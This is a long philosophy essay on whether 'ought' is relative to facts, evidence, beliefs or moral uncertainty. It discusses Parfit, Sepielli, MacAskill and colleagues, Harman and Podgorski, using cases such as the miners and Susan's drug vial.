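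Andrić claims only that the mine case supports perspectivism, and he leaves open why Oedipus seems to support the other side. A Divider can explain this by saying that people judge some past acts by the facts and others by the evidence, and use "ought" for both.

### Must an "ought" be able to guide action?

These cases reflect a general argument that morality is practical, so a moral theory must be usable by people who have to act. Graham asks who must be able to use it, and how. It can't be everyone, since a small child or someone who always reasons badly could not use any theory. And some uncertain people can use an objective theory. Suppose Lopez knows that pressing a button has a 50 per cent chance of producing more utility than doing nothing and a 50 per cent chance of making no difference. If she accepts objective utilitarianism, she will press it. In harder cases, people can apply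 a reasonable decision theory to the objective theory's verdicts on the possible outcomes, much as a selfish person might do with a theory of well-being. Critics may object that these people are not using the objective theory alone. Graham replies that perspectivist theories also have to be supplemented, because nobody can apply one without logic.

Decision theory is less morally neutral than the comparison with logic suggests. If the rescuers become 92 per cent sure of shaft A, a risk-neutral rescuer will close gate 1 and a more cautious one will close gate 3. They can agree on every objective verdict and still disagree about how much risk to take with other people's lives, which looks like a moral question. An objectivist who leaves this question to decision theory has omitted part of morality from the objective theory.

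Fox's version of the argument avoids the dispute about who must be able to use a theory. On guidance, Fox assumes only that a theory can *sometimes* guide someone correctly, meaning that she does what it requires because she correctly recognises that it requires it. Fox argues that this could never happen if objectivism were true. Fox also assumes that objectivists about what to do must be objectivists about what to believe. In support, Fox points out that objectivists often argue from advice, and that people also advise each other about what to believe, based on facts the other person lacks. An objectivist who rejects this assumption has to explain why advice is good evidence for objectivism about what to do but not about what to believe.

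Michael Vollmer's *Inability, perspective, and the deliberative ought* (2026) discusses a guidance principle that philosophers also use to argue that the deliberative "ought" is limited by the agent's perspective or by what is feasible for the agent. These limits can conflict. If Chen's evidence misleads her about what she is able to do, a perspectivist has to decide whether she ought to do something that she reasonably but wrongly thinks she can do.

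### Keeping one sense of "wrong" and changing what is given

One compromise is to keep a single sense of "wrong" and vary the information. In The Philosophers' Magazine, Dancy and Muñoz consider asking whether an act would be wrong given all the facts, given only what the agent believes, given only the evidence available to her, or given what *we* know even if she doesn't. Each question uses the same concept, and with all four we can make every criticism that Parfit's senses allow. This approach also seems neater than inventing a separate term of criticism for each kind of failing, which they also consider.

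They reject the compromise because they cannot make sense of "given only". For example, the claim "given only that she promised, she ought to do it" can't be about a world in which her promise is the only fact, because there is no such world. It also can't be about a world with no other *relevant* facts, because either someone forced her to promise or nobody did, and either fact would be relevant. Similarly, whether you ought to rescue the child drowning in front of you depends partly on whether two more are drowning behind you. They conclude, unhappily, that we must choose between Parfit's list of senses and a list of critical terms.

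"Given only" can describe a limited state of information, though their objection assumes that it describes a world containing only the given facts. Given only that a playing card is red, the probability that it is a heart is one half. Nobody who says this is imagining a card with no number on it. Similarly, the rescuers' evidence makes the miners equally likely to be in each shaft, and we can ask what the rescuers ought to do given only that evidence.

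The objection has more force when the information is a single fact, such as a promise, and nothing indicates how likely it is that the promise was forced. We then have to supply background assumptions, and different assumptions can give different answers. An agent's whole body of evidence usually includes enough background to avoid this. So the compromise may work for the cases Parfit cares about, if it comes with an account of probability. But it would not settle the Debaters' question, because they would still ask which body of information matters when someone has to decide.

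### Trying, and speaking of chances

Sepielli's "best try" definition explains how a Divider's two "oughts" are related. In *Subjective Normativity and Action Guidance* (2012), the best try is an attempt to do what is objectively *valuable*, where an act's value is the strength of the reasons for it. He avoids saying "objectively best" because that would bring back the advice Parfit called too simple, to do whatever is most likely to be best. Suppose one act has a 0.51 chance of a value of 100 and a 0.49 chance of a value of −1,000,000, while another is certain to have a value of 99. The first is more likely to be best, but its expected value is about −490,000, and clearly I ought to do the second. Dorsey similarly objects that definitions like Parfit's derive the subjective "ought" from objective *requirements*, when they should start from reasons, which vary in strength.

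The definition leaves open how much risk to take, so the cautious rescuer and the risk-neutral one can both accept it while disagreeing about which try is better. An objectivist might say that the definition makes the subjective "ought" unnecessary, just as investors have no need for "subjective money". Sepielli replies that asking for one's best try is just another way of asking what one subjectively ought to do.

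Sepielli specifies which kind of probability makes one try better than another. I can *report* a belief by saying "I believe the bank is open", or *express* it by saying "The bank is open." Credences work the same way. "My credence in rain is 0.6" is a report about me, while "There's a 0.6 chance of rain" expresses the credence and is about the weather. In 2012 Sepielli called the second kind of statement a statement of minimal probability, and later one of epistemic probability. He explains its meaning by the credence it expresses, so it doesn't commit the speaker to any extra fact in the world called a probability.

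Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella thinks "It's probably going to rain, so I ought to take one." She doesn't consult facts about her own mind. If she did, Sepielli argues, her conclusion would have no more practical force for her than a conclusion about what to do given her neighbour's beliefs. This helps answer Kiesewetter's objection about the stranger's beliefs, because people decide by looking at the situation and not at anyone's beliefs about it, even their own. It also means the sense of "ought" Sepielli considers most important for guiding action is neither belief-relative nor evidence-relative in Parfit's sense.

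On this account, the two "oughts" should never seem to conflict from the agent's point of view. The Positive Link rules out a conflict when I am sure that I objectively ought to do something. If I am unsure, my thoughts about the objective "ought" don't point to any one act, and only the subjective "ought" guides me.

Jill is the hard case, because she is certain that the safe drug is *not* what she objectively ought to prescribe. Sepielli says that she has no further conflict to resolve, since she already took into account that the safe drug isn't the best for her patient when she judged it her best try. He borrows a comparison with fairness from the philosopher John Broome. If two children each want the whole cake, half each is neither child's first choice, but someone who has judged that split fair doesn't then have to weigh fairness against the children's first choices.

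This convincingly describes what it is like to be Jill, but a perspectivist can accept all of it. If she always follows the subjective "ought" when it differs from the objective one, then the subjective "ought" seems to be the one that settles what she ought to do. Sepielli thinks that saying so makes no practical difference, because people will act on objective norms when certain and subjective norms when uncertain, whichever they call "what I ought to do". On this view, the remaining dispute is about words, like an argument over whether a vodka martini is really a martini.

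The New Miners Puzzle is a harder test because the rescuers are sure that they objectively ought to block a shaft, yet their best try is to block neither. Sepielli can still say that they feel no conflict, but only for the reason he gives in Jill's case, that they have already weighed what might happen.

### Apology, compensation and intervention

Debaters have a good reply to the charge that their dispute makes no practical difference. When I decide what to do, I can't see a difference between the facts and my current beliefs, but I can see one between the facts and other people's beliefs, or my own past beliefs. If I think I did wrong, I may apologise or pay compensation. If I think you are wrong to use force against someone, I may try to stop you. An objectivist and a perspectivist could therefore act differently, and the answer "right in one sense, wrong in another" doesn't settle whether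 to apologise.

Dividers can answer, as Sepielli suggests, by skipping the verdict on the original act and asking directly whom we ought to compensate or restrain now. The light switch case supports the dividers. An onlooker who knows about the bomb may grab Chen's arm, even though all Chen's evidence favours flipping the switch. If Chen flips it before anyone stops her, nobody should resent her, but the person who wired the bomb owes the victims' families a great deal. Whether to intervene depends on what the onlooker knows, whether to resent Chen depends on what she believed, and who owes compensation depends on who wired the bomb. No single verdict on Chen's act seems to settle all three questions.

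A Debater can agree with Graham that blame follows a different standard and still say that wrongness determines whether others may use force. Suppose the onlooker has no time to explain, and Chen, reasonably taking him for an attacker, fights back. A Debater will say it matters whether Chen was about to act wrongly, because that may determine whether she has a right to resist. A Divider will say that a passer-by deciding whom to hold back needs to ask what *he* ought to do, given what he knows about the switch, the bomb, Chen and the onlooker.

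## Can "ought" also be relative to uncertainty about morality?

Parfit's three senses vary the information about non-moral facts and hold morality fixed. Someone may know exactly how a farm treats its hens and still be unsure whether it is wrong to eat them. Since she isn't missing any non-moral facts, eating the hens is either wrong in all three senses or wrong in none, and she doesn't know which.

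Parfit's fourth sense, the moral-belief-relative sense, does depend on moral beliefs. As Dancy and Muñoz quote him in The Philosophers' Magazine, an act is wrong in this sense just when the agent believes it to be wrong in the ordinary sense. To borrow their example, if I sincerely believe that one should never be kind to anyone under eleven, then it is wrong in this sense for me to comfort a crying toddler. But the definition requires outright belief. Someone with a credence (a degree of belief) of 0.5 that eating hens is wrong doesn't believe that it is wrong, so for her it isn't wrong in this sense, however serious a wrong she thinks it would be.

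### Susan's choice

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord 2020) describes a doctor, Susan, who has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human called Anne and a chimpanzee called Charlotte. The whole vial would cure Charlotte completely, or save Anne but leave her with a disability that halves her welfare. If Susan splits the drug, both will live at slightly less than half of full welfare. Susan knows all this and is certain that welfare should simply be added up. But she thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts as much as a human's and that it doesn't count at all.

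An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for it according to a given moral theory. Here it is just the total welfare that the theory counts.

| | Anne's welfare | Charlotte's welfare | Choiceworthiness if chimpanzees don't count | Choiceworthiness if they count fully | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split | 49 | 49 | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
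| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |

The last column uses the same method as for the floodgates in the mine, with moral theories in place of shafts. Splitting scores 0.5 × 49 + 0.5 × 98 = 73.5, while the other two options score 50 each. If *q* is her credence that chimpanzees count fully, splitting scores 49 + 49*q* and the other two options score 50 and 100*q*, so splitting is best whenever *q* is between about 0.02 and 0.96.

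The sum assumes that the two theories share a scale, so that one unit of choiceworthiness counts the same on both. This is plausible for Susan, because the theories agree about Anne's welfare and differ only about Charlotte's. The scales needn't match exactly, either. With even credences, splitting would remain best unless we multiplied all the figures in the "count fully" column by more than 24.5 or divided them by more than 48. Other comparisons are much harder. Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, gives the example of someone torn between utilitarianism and Kantianism who could push one person in front of a train to save five. It is hard to know how to begin working out whether letting the five die is as bad for the utilitarian as killing the one is for the Kantian.

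Sometimes we don't need a common scale. In another of MacAskill and colleagues' examples, Jane would enjoy foie gras and vegetarian risotto equally. She leans towards thinking that animal welfare doesn't matter, but takes seriously the view that it does. The risotto is better on one view and no worse on the other, so it seems she ought to order it.

Splitting the drug, by contrast, is wrong on both of Susan's theories as MacAskill and colleagues use the word, because each theory ranks another option as more choiceworthy. Yet it seems to be what she ought to do, since either alternative risks a grave wrong. They infer that this "ought" has a different sense from the "ought" in the theories. If the sense were the same, concluding that she ought to split would contradict both theories, and she would have to revise her credences in them, which she has no reason to do.

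None of Parfit's senses supplies the missing "ought". Susan's non-moral beliefs are true and well supported, so the fact-relative, evidence-relative and belief-relative senses all favour whichever patient the true moral theory favours, who in the story is Charlotte. His fourth sense, the moral-belief-relative one, does worse because it makes splitting the only wrong option. Susan is certain that splitting is wrong but only half sure that each of the other options is.

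The case is better evidence that Susan's moral uncertainty matters than that "ought" has a second sense. A perspectivist could say that her two theories are about how much Charlotte's welfare matters, and that what she ought to do depends on her evidence about both that and the drug. On this view, neither theory by itself implies that splitting is wrong for someone in Susan's position, so the contradiction disappears. Objectivists have more trouble with the case, especially with a variant from a footnote. In it, Susan can pay $5 for a letter from her future self, who has thought hard about chimpanzees and explains her conclusions. On either theory, paying and then helping the right patient is worse than helping that patient without paying, yet it seems that she ought to buy the letter.

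### A moral "ought" or a rational one?

MacAskill and colleagues offer two ways of understanding what Susan ought to do. One is that morality has levels. Utilitarianism and Kantianism are theories of what we ought to do at the first level, and a second-level moral "ought" applies when we are unsure which of them is right. They support this by noting that we criticise people morally for doing something they think is very likely wrong when they know of an option that carries no such risk.

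The other is that the "ought" is one of rationality. Suppose Susan is conscientious, meaning she prefers doing right to doing wrong and cares more about avoiding serious wrongs than minor ones. Ordinary decision theory then determines what she ought rationally to do given those preferences and her credences, just as it would if she were investing money. On this reading, the "ought" resembles the one in Parfit's snake example, where you ought rationally to run.

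Michael Zimmerman objects that a norm of rationality doesn't apply to people who don't care about right and wrong. MacAskill and colleagues reply that we can still assess such people by asking what a conscientious and rational person with their credences would do. A callous doctor who gambles with Charlotte's life falls short of a virtue, because a conscientious and rational person with the same credences wouldn't take that gamble. This standard gives MacAskill and colleagues a kind of moral "ought", though they think the label matters little and call options more or less "appropriate" instead.

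Barry and Tomlin (2016), in *Moral Uncertainty and Permissibility*, hold that the "ought" that is relative to moral uncertainty is a moral one, though they add that one can accept their approach to moral uncertainty without agreeing. If two people perform the same wrong act, one knowing it is wrong and the other reasonably unaware, Barry and Tomlin think the first commits an additional moral wrong. They think someone who strongly suspects the act is wrong also makes a moral error. If they are right, a person who takes moral risks is guilty of more than poor reasoning.

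Brian Weatherson instead worries that people guided by the chance of doing wrong are moral fetishists, who care about rightness as such when they should care about what makes acts right, such as relieving suffering. MacAskill and colleagues answer that a good person cares about both. They add that Weatherson himself allows someone to avoid an act because it might be cowardly, and people can be unsure how much cowardice or kindness matters. Susan's case can be restated so that she never thinks about "wrongness", only about whether Charlotte's life matters as much as Anne's.

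### Parfit's labels, extended

In their book, MacAskill and colleagues argue for the second "ought" using the older vocabulary of objective and subjective norms rather than Parfit's terms. They take no position on whether a person's actual credences matter or the credences that person ought to have, which is close to Parfit's choice between beliefs and evidence. MacAskill does use Parfit's terms in a note in *Normative Uncertainty* (2014), the doctoral thesis behind much of the book, where he compares norms for moral uncertainty with the dispute over whether moral norms are "evidence-relative or belief-relative in some way".

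Barry and Tomlin cite Parfit and explicitly argue that we should distinguish facts, evidence and beliefs about morality just as he does for empirical matters. The two sets of distinctions can be combined in nine ways. An example from Harman shows how what someone ought to do can differ across three of them. John's sixteen-year-old daughter wants the morning-after pill, and John is sure it would be wrong to give it to her. He also has the pill mixed up with an aspirin. If he is wrong about the morality, then given all the facts he ought to hand her what he thinks is the aspirin. Given his non-moral beliefs and the true morality, he ought to hand her what he thinks is the morning-after pill. Given all his beliefs, he ought to hand her neither.

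Barry and Tomlin call their topic "moral-belief-relative permissibility", but they mean something broader than Parfit's fourth sense. They imagine a woman who is 51 per cent confident that abortion is permissible and 49 per cent confident that it is a serious wrong akin to murder. She is sure that carrying the pregnancy to term is permissible. She doesn't believe that abortion is wrong, so it isn't wrong in Parfit's sense, but Barry and Tomlin hold that it is impermissible given her credences.

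### Harman's objection

Harman calls the view that moral credences affect what people ought to do "uncertaintism", and she thinks it is false. She discusses a father who has promised to teach his daughter to drive, as he taught her twin brother. After listening to speeches about the proper place of women, he has a 10 per cent credence that teaching her would be gravely wrong and a 90 per cent credence that refusing would be wrong, though not very seriously. If he thinks that teaching her would be more than nine times as bad as refusing, expected choiceworthiness favours refusing. Harman says that he plainly ought to teach her, and that his daughter could reasonably resent him if he didn't.

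Harman's main argument starts from the claim that people are blameworthy only for doing what they subjectively ought not to do. If subjective oughts depend on moral credences in the way proposed, then anyone who is certain of a vicious moral view is blameless for acting on it. But a Mafia member who kills innocent people out of a sincere sense of duty to the "family" is a paradigm of someone blameworthy. He knows that he is killing innocent people, and Harman thinks this is enough to make him blameworthy.

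Moving from belief-relative to evidence-relative oughts, which would replace his actual credences with justified ones, doesn't help. If people can be justified in holding false moral views because others taught them those views, the killer may be justified in holding his, and Harman thinks he is no less to blame.

According to Harman's alternative, "actualism", what people subjectively ought to do usually depends on their non-moral beliefs and on the moral theory that is *actually* true. This is very close to Parfit's belief-relative sense, which he also uses when he discusses blame. In effect, Harman claims that Parfit's scheme was complete without a sense of "ought" relative to moral beliefs.

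An uncertaintist may reply that there is no disagreement, because the father ought to teach his daughter in one sense and ought not to in another. Harman responds with a dilemma. If the uncertaintist means what the father ought to do in light of *all* his beliefs, moral and non-moral, Harman argues that the claim is false. Her analogy is Mary, who believes that a bad way of reasoning is a good one. Mary's belief doesn't make the reasoning any better, so she shouldn't accept its conclusions, even taking that belief into account.

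The uncertaintist might instead be making a claim about what the father ought to do in light of his moral beliefs alone. Harman grants that such a claim may be true but finds it uninteresting. Similarly, suppose Nora knows that scientists agree the earth is more than 6,000 years old, and that Tom says it isn't. Given only what Tom says, she should believe him, but that fact is of no use to anyone.

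Mary's case shows that being sure of a rule doesn't make it a good one, but it leaves open whether doubts about a rule matter. Harman herself discusses a man who reasons well but, because of someone he respects, has a 10 per cent credence that his way of reasoning is bad. She finds it plausible that he should be a little less confident in his conclusion. She says an actualist can accept this because belief and action may work differently, but if they do, Mary's case is less relevant to the father's.

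### Sepielli's replies

In *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, Sepielli (2017) denies that he must side with the father. In his version of uncertaintism, rightness depends not on the agent's credences but on epistemic probabilities, the kind people state when they express a credence. The father gives some credence to the claim about women's proper role, but Sepielli, expressing his own credences, puts its probability at "zero or thereabouts", so he can say that the father ought to teach his daughter. Sepielli also questions the link with blame, since a subjective "ought" might have uses other than excusing people.

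Sepielli acknowledges that this gives up the belief-relative "ought" as a standard for judging others, but it changes little for the father himself. When he expresses his credence, he will say "There's a 10 per cent chance that teaching her is gravely wrong", and he will refuse to teach her on that basis. Sepielli can tell him that he has the probability wrong, but an actualist can tell him that too.

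The reply also creates a problem in Susan's case. An onlooker who is certain that chimpanzees count fully will assign that view a probability of 1 and conclude that Susan ought to give Charlotte the whole vial. But the case was meant to show that she ought to split the drug even if chimpanzees do count fully. To reach that conclusion, the onlooker has to return to Susan's own credences or to those her evidence supports. MacAskill and colleagues cite Sepielli's chapter as a defence of using the credences that people ought to have, but that is a different standard from using the probabilities an onlooker would state.

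Sepielli agrees that the "ought" in Nora's case is useless, as is an "ought" based only on the reasons *for* getting a Cthulhu tattoo on a dare. But he thinks an "ought" relative to only part of what we believe can still be important, if it is the right part. In his view, the probabilities of moral claims are important because they determine a morally uncertain person's best try at doing what she has objective reason to do. He suspects that critics also rely on these probabilities whenever they face a hard moral choice.

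Sepielli answers the charge that uncertaintism is false by distinguishing orders of subjective rightness. First-order subjective rightness depends on the probabilities of non-moral claims together with the true moral theory, as in actualism. Second-order subjective rightness depends on the probabilities of the moral theories. If chimpanzees count fully, it is first-order right for Susan to give Charlotte everything but second-order right, given her credences, to split. He thinks the two orders are incommensurable, so nothing is subjectively right overall.

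He argues that the two standards, like the objective and subjective "ought", never seem to conflict from the agent's point of view, so having both needn't paralyse her. While Susan is uncertain, she can't use the first-order standard, because she doesn't know what it requires.

I expect an actualist to challenge Sepielli on how his two replies fit together. He complains that Harman cannot explain what is wrong with people who fail to do what they regard as right in light of the probabilities. But this failing depends on how things look to the agent, and Sepielli's reply about the father gave the agent's credences no role in making acts right. He could call the failing irrationality rather than wrongness, but he would then still have a belief-relative standard, much like the rational "ought" that MacAskill and colleagues describe.

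### The angel's present

Actualism has its own problem, which Podgorski illustrates in *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem* with the case of Heloise, an ethics professor. An angel who never lies and knows exactly what is good brings her a box and tells her that something very good will happen if she opens it. She can tell from a squeal inside that it holds either an azzip or a buzzip, both rare creatures. She splits her credence evenly between two theories of value. On theory A, releasing an azzip has a value of 1 and releasing a buzzip has a value of −2. On theory B, these values are swapped. Theory A is true.

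Heloise should obviously open the box, because whichever theory is true, the angel has brought the right creature. But actualism combines the true theory with her non-moral credences, which are 0.5 for each creature. The expected value of opening the box is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5, so actualism implies that she should leave it shut. This calculation ignores the link between her two uncertainties. If theory A is true, the box holds an azzip, and if theory B is true, it holds a buzzip, so the value of opening it is 1 either way. Podgorski argues that most existing forms of uncertaintism make the same mistake but can be corrected fairly easily, while views that ignore moral uncertainty cannot be corrected as easily.

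Harman accepts something similar in a note. An oracle tells a man with terrible moral views that pressing a button is morally required, and he infers that pressing it must do one of the things he wrongly approves of. Actualism implies he shouldn't press it. She admits this might seem bizarre, but finds it less strange if he is to blame for his views. It is harder to blame Heloise for hers, since Podgorski suggests her two theories could be hedonistic and preference utilitarianism.

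### Uncertainty all the way up

Susan may also be unsure how to act when she is morally uncertain, for example whether to maximise expected choiceworthiness or follow the theory she thinks most likely. She then needs a further rule to choose between those rules, and she may be unsure about that one too. MacAskill and colleagues credit this regress argument to Weatherson's *Running Risks Morally* (2014). It supports his view that moral uncertainty calls for no special "ought", and that people simply ought to do what the true moral theory requires.

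MacAskill and colleagues reply that a person can be uncertain at any given level without being uncertain at every level at once, just as any runner can win a race without every runner winning it. People soon stop understanding what the higher levels mean. So Susan can move up the levels until she reaches one where she has no doubts, perhaps because she has never considered it, and follow the theory she finds there. They concede that this doesn't help someone who is uncertain at every level.

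The regress is a bigger problem for Sepielli, because he holds that an act can't be my best try unless I am sure that it is. His partial answer is that I may become sure which act to choose without becoming sure of a theory. Suppose Susan is 51 per cent confident that chimpanzees don't count. Under the rule "follow the most likely theory", she should give Anne everything, while under the rule "hedge according to the stakes", she should split. Suppose also that her credence in hedging is 0.8. At the next level up, following the most likely rule means hedging, and so splitting. Hedging between the two rules also favours splitting if the stakes are equal under each. On Sepielli's illustrative figures, each rule assigns 10 to the act it favours and −10 to the other, so splitting scores 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 and giving Anne everything scores −6.

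He admits that agreement is harder to reach when people distinguish more options or more rules, for example by separating different degrees of caution about risk. Even then, someone might become sure that two of her options are better than all the rest, and so know to reject the others, without knowing which of the two is best.

Any answer of this kind has to end with a norm that applies to people whether or not they accept it. MacAskill and colleagues point out that this is true even of "Deal with moral uncertainty in whatever way you see fit." An actualist can ask why first-order morality shouldn't apply to Susan in the same way, with no need for norms about moral uncertainty. The best reply is that she can't use it to decide, because she doesn't know how much a chimpanzee matters and so can't tell what the true theory requires. If she has no doubts about hedging, she can split the drug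 without settling that question.
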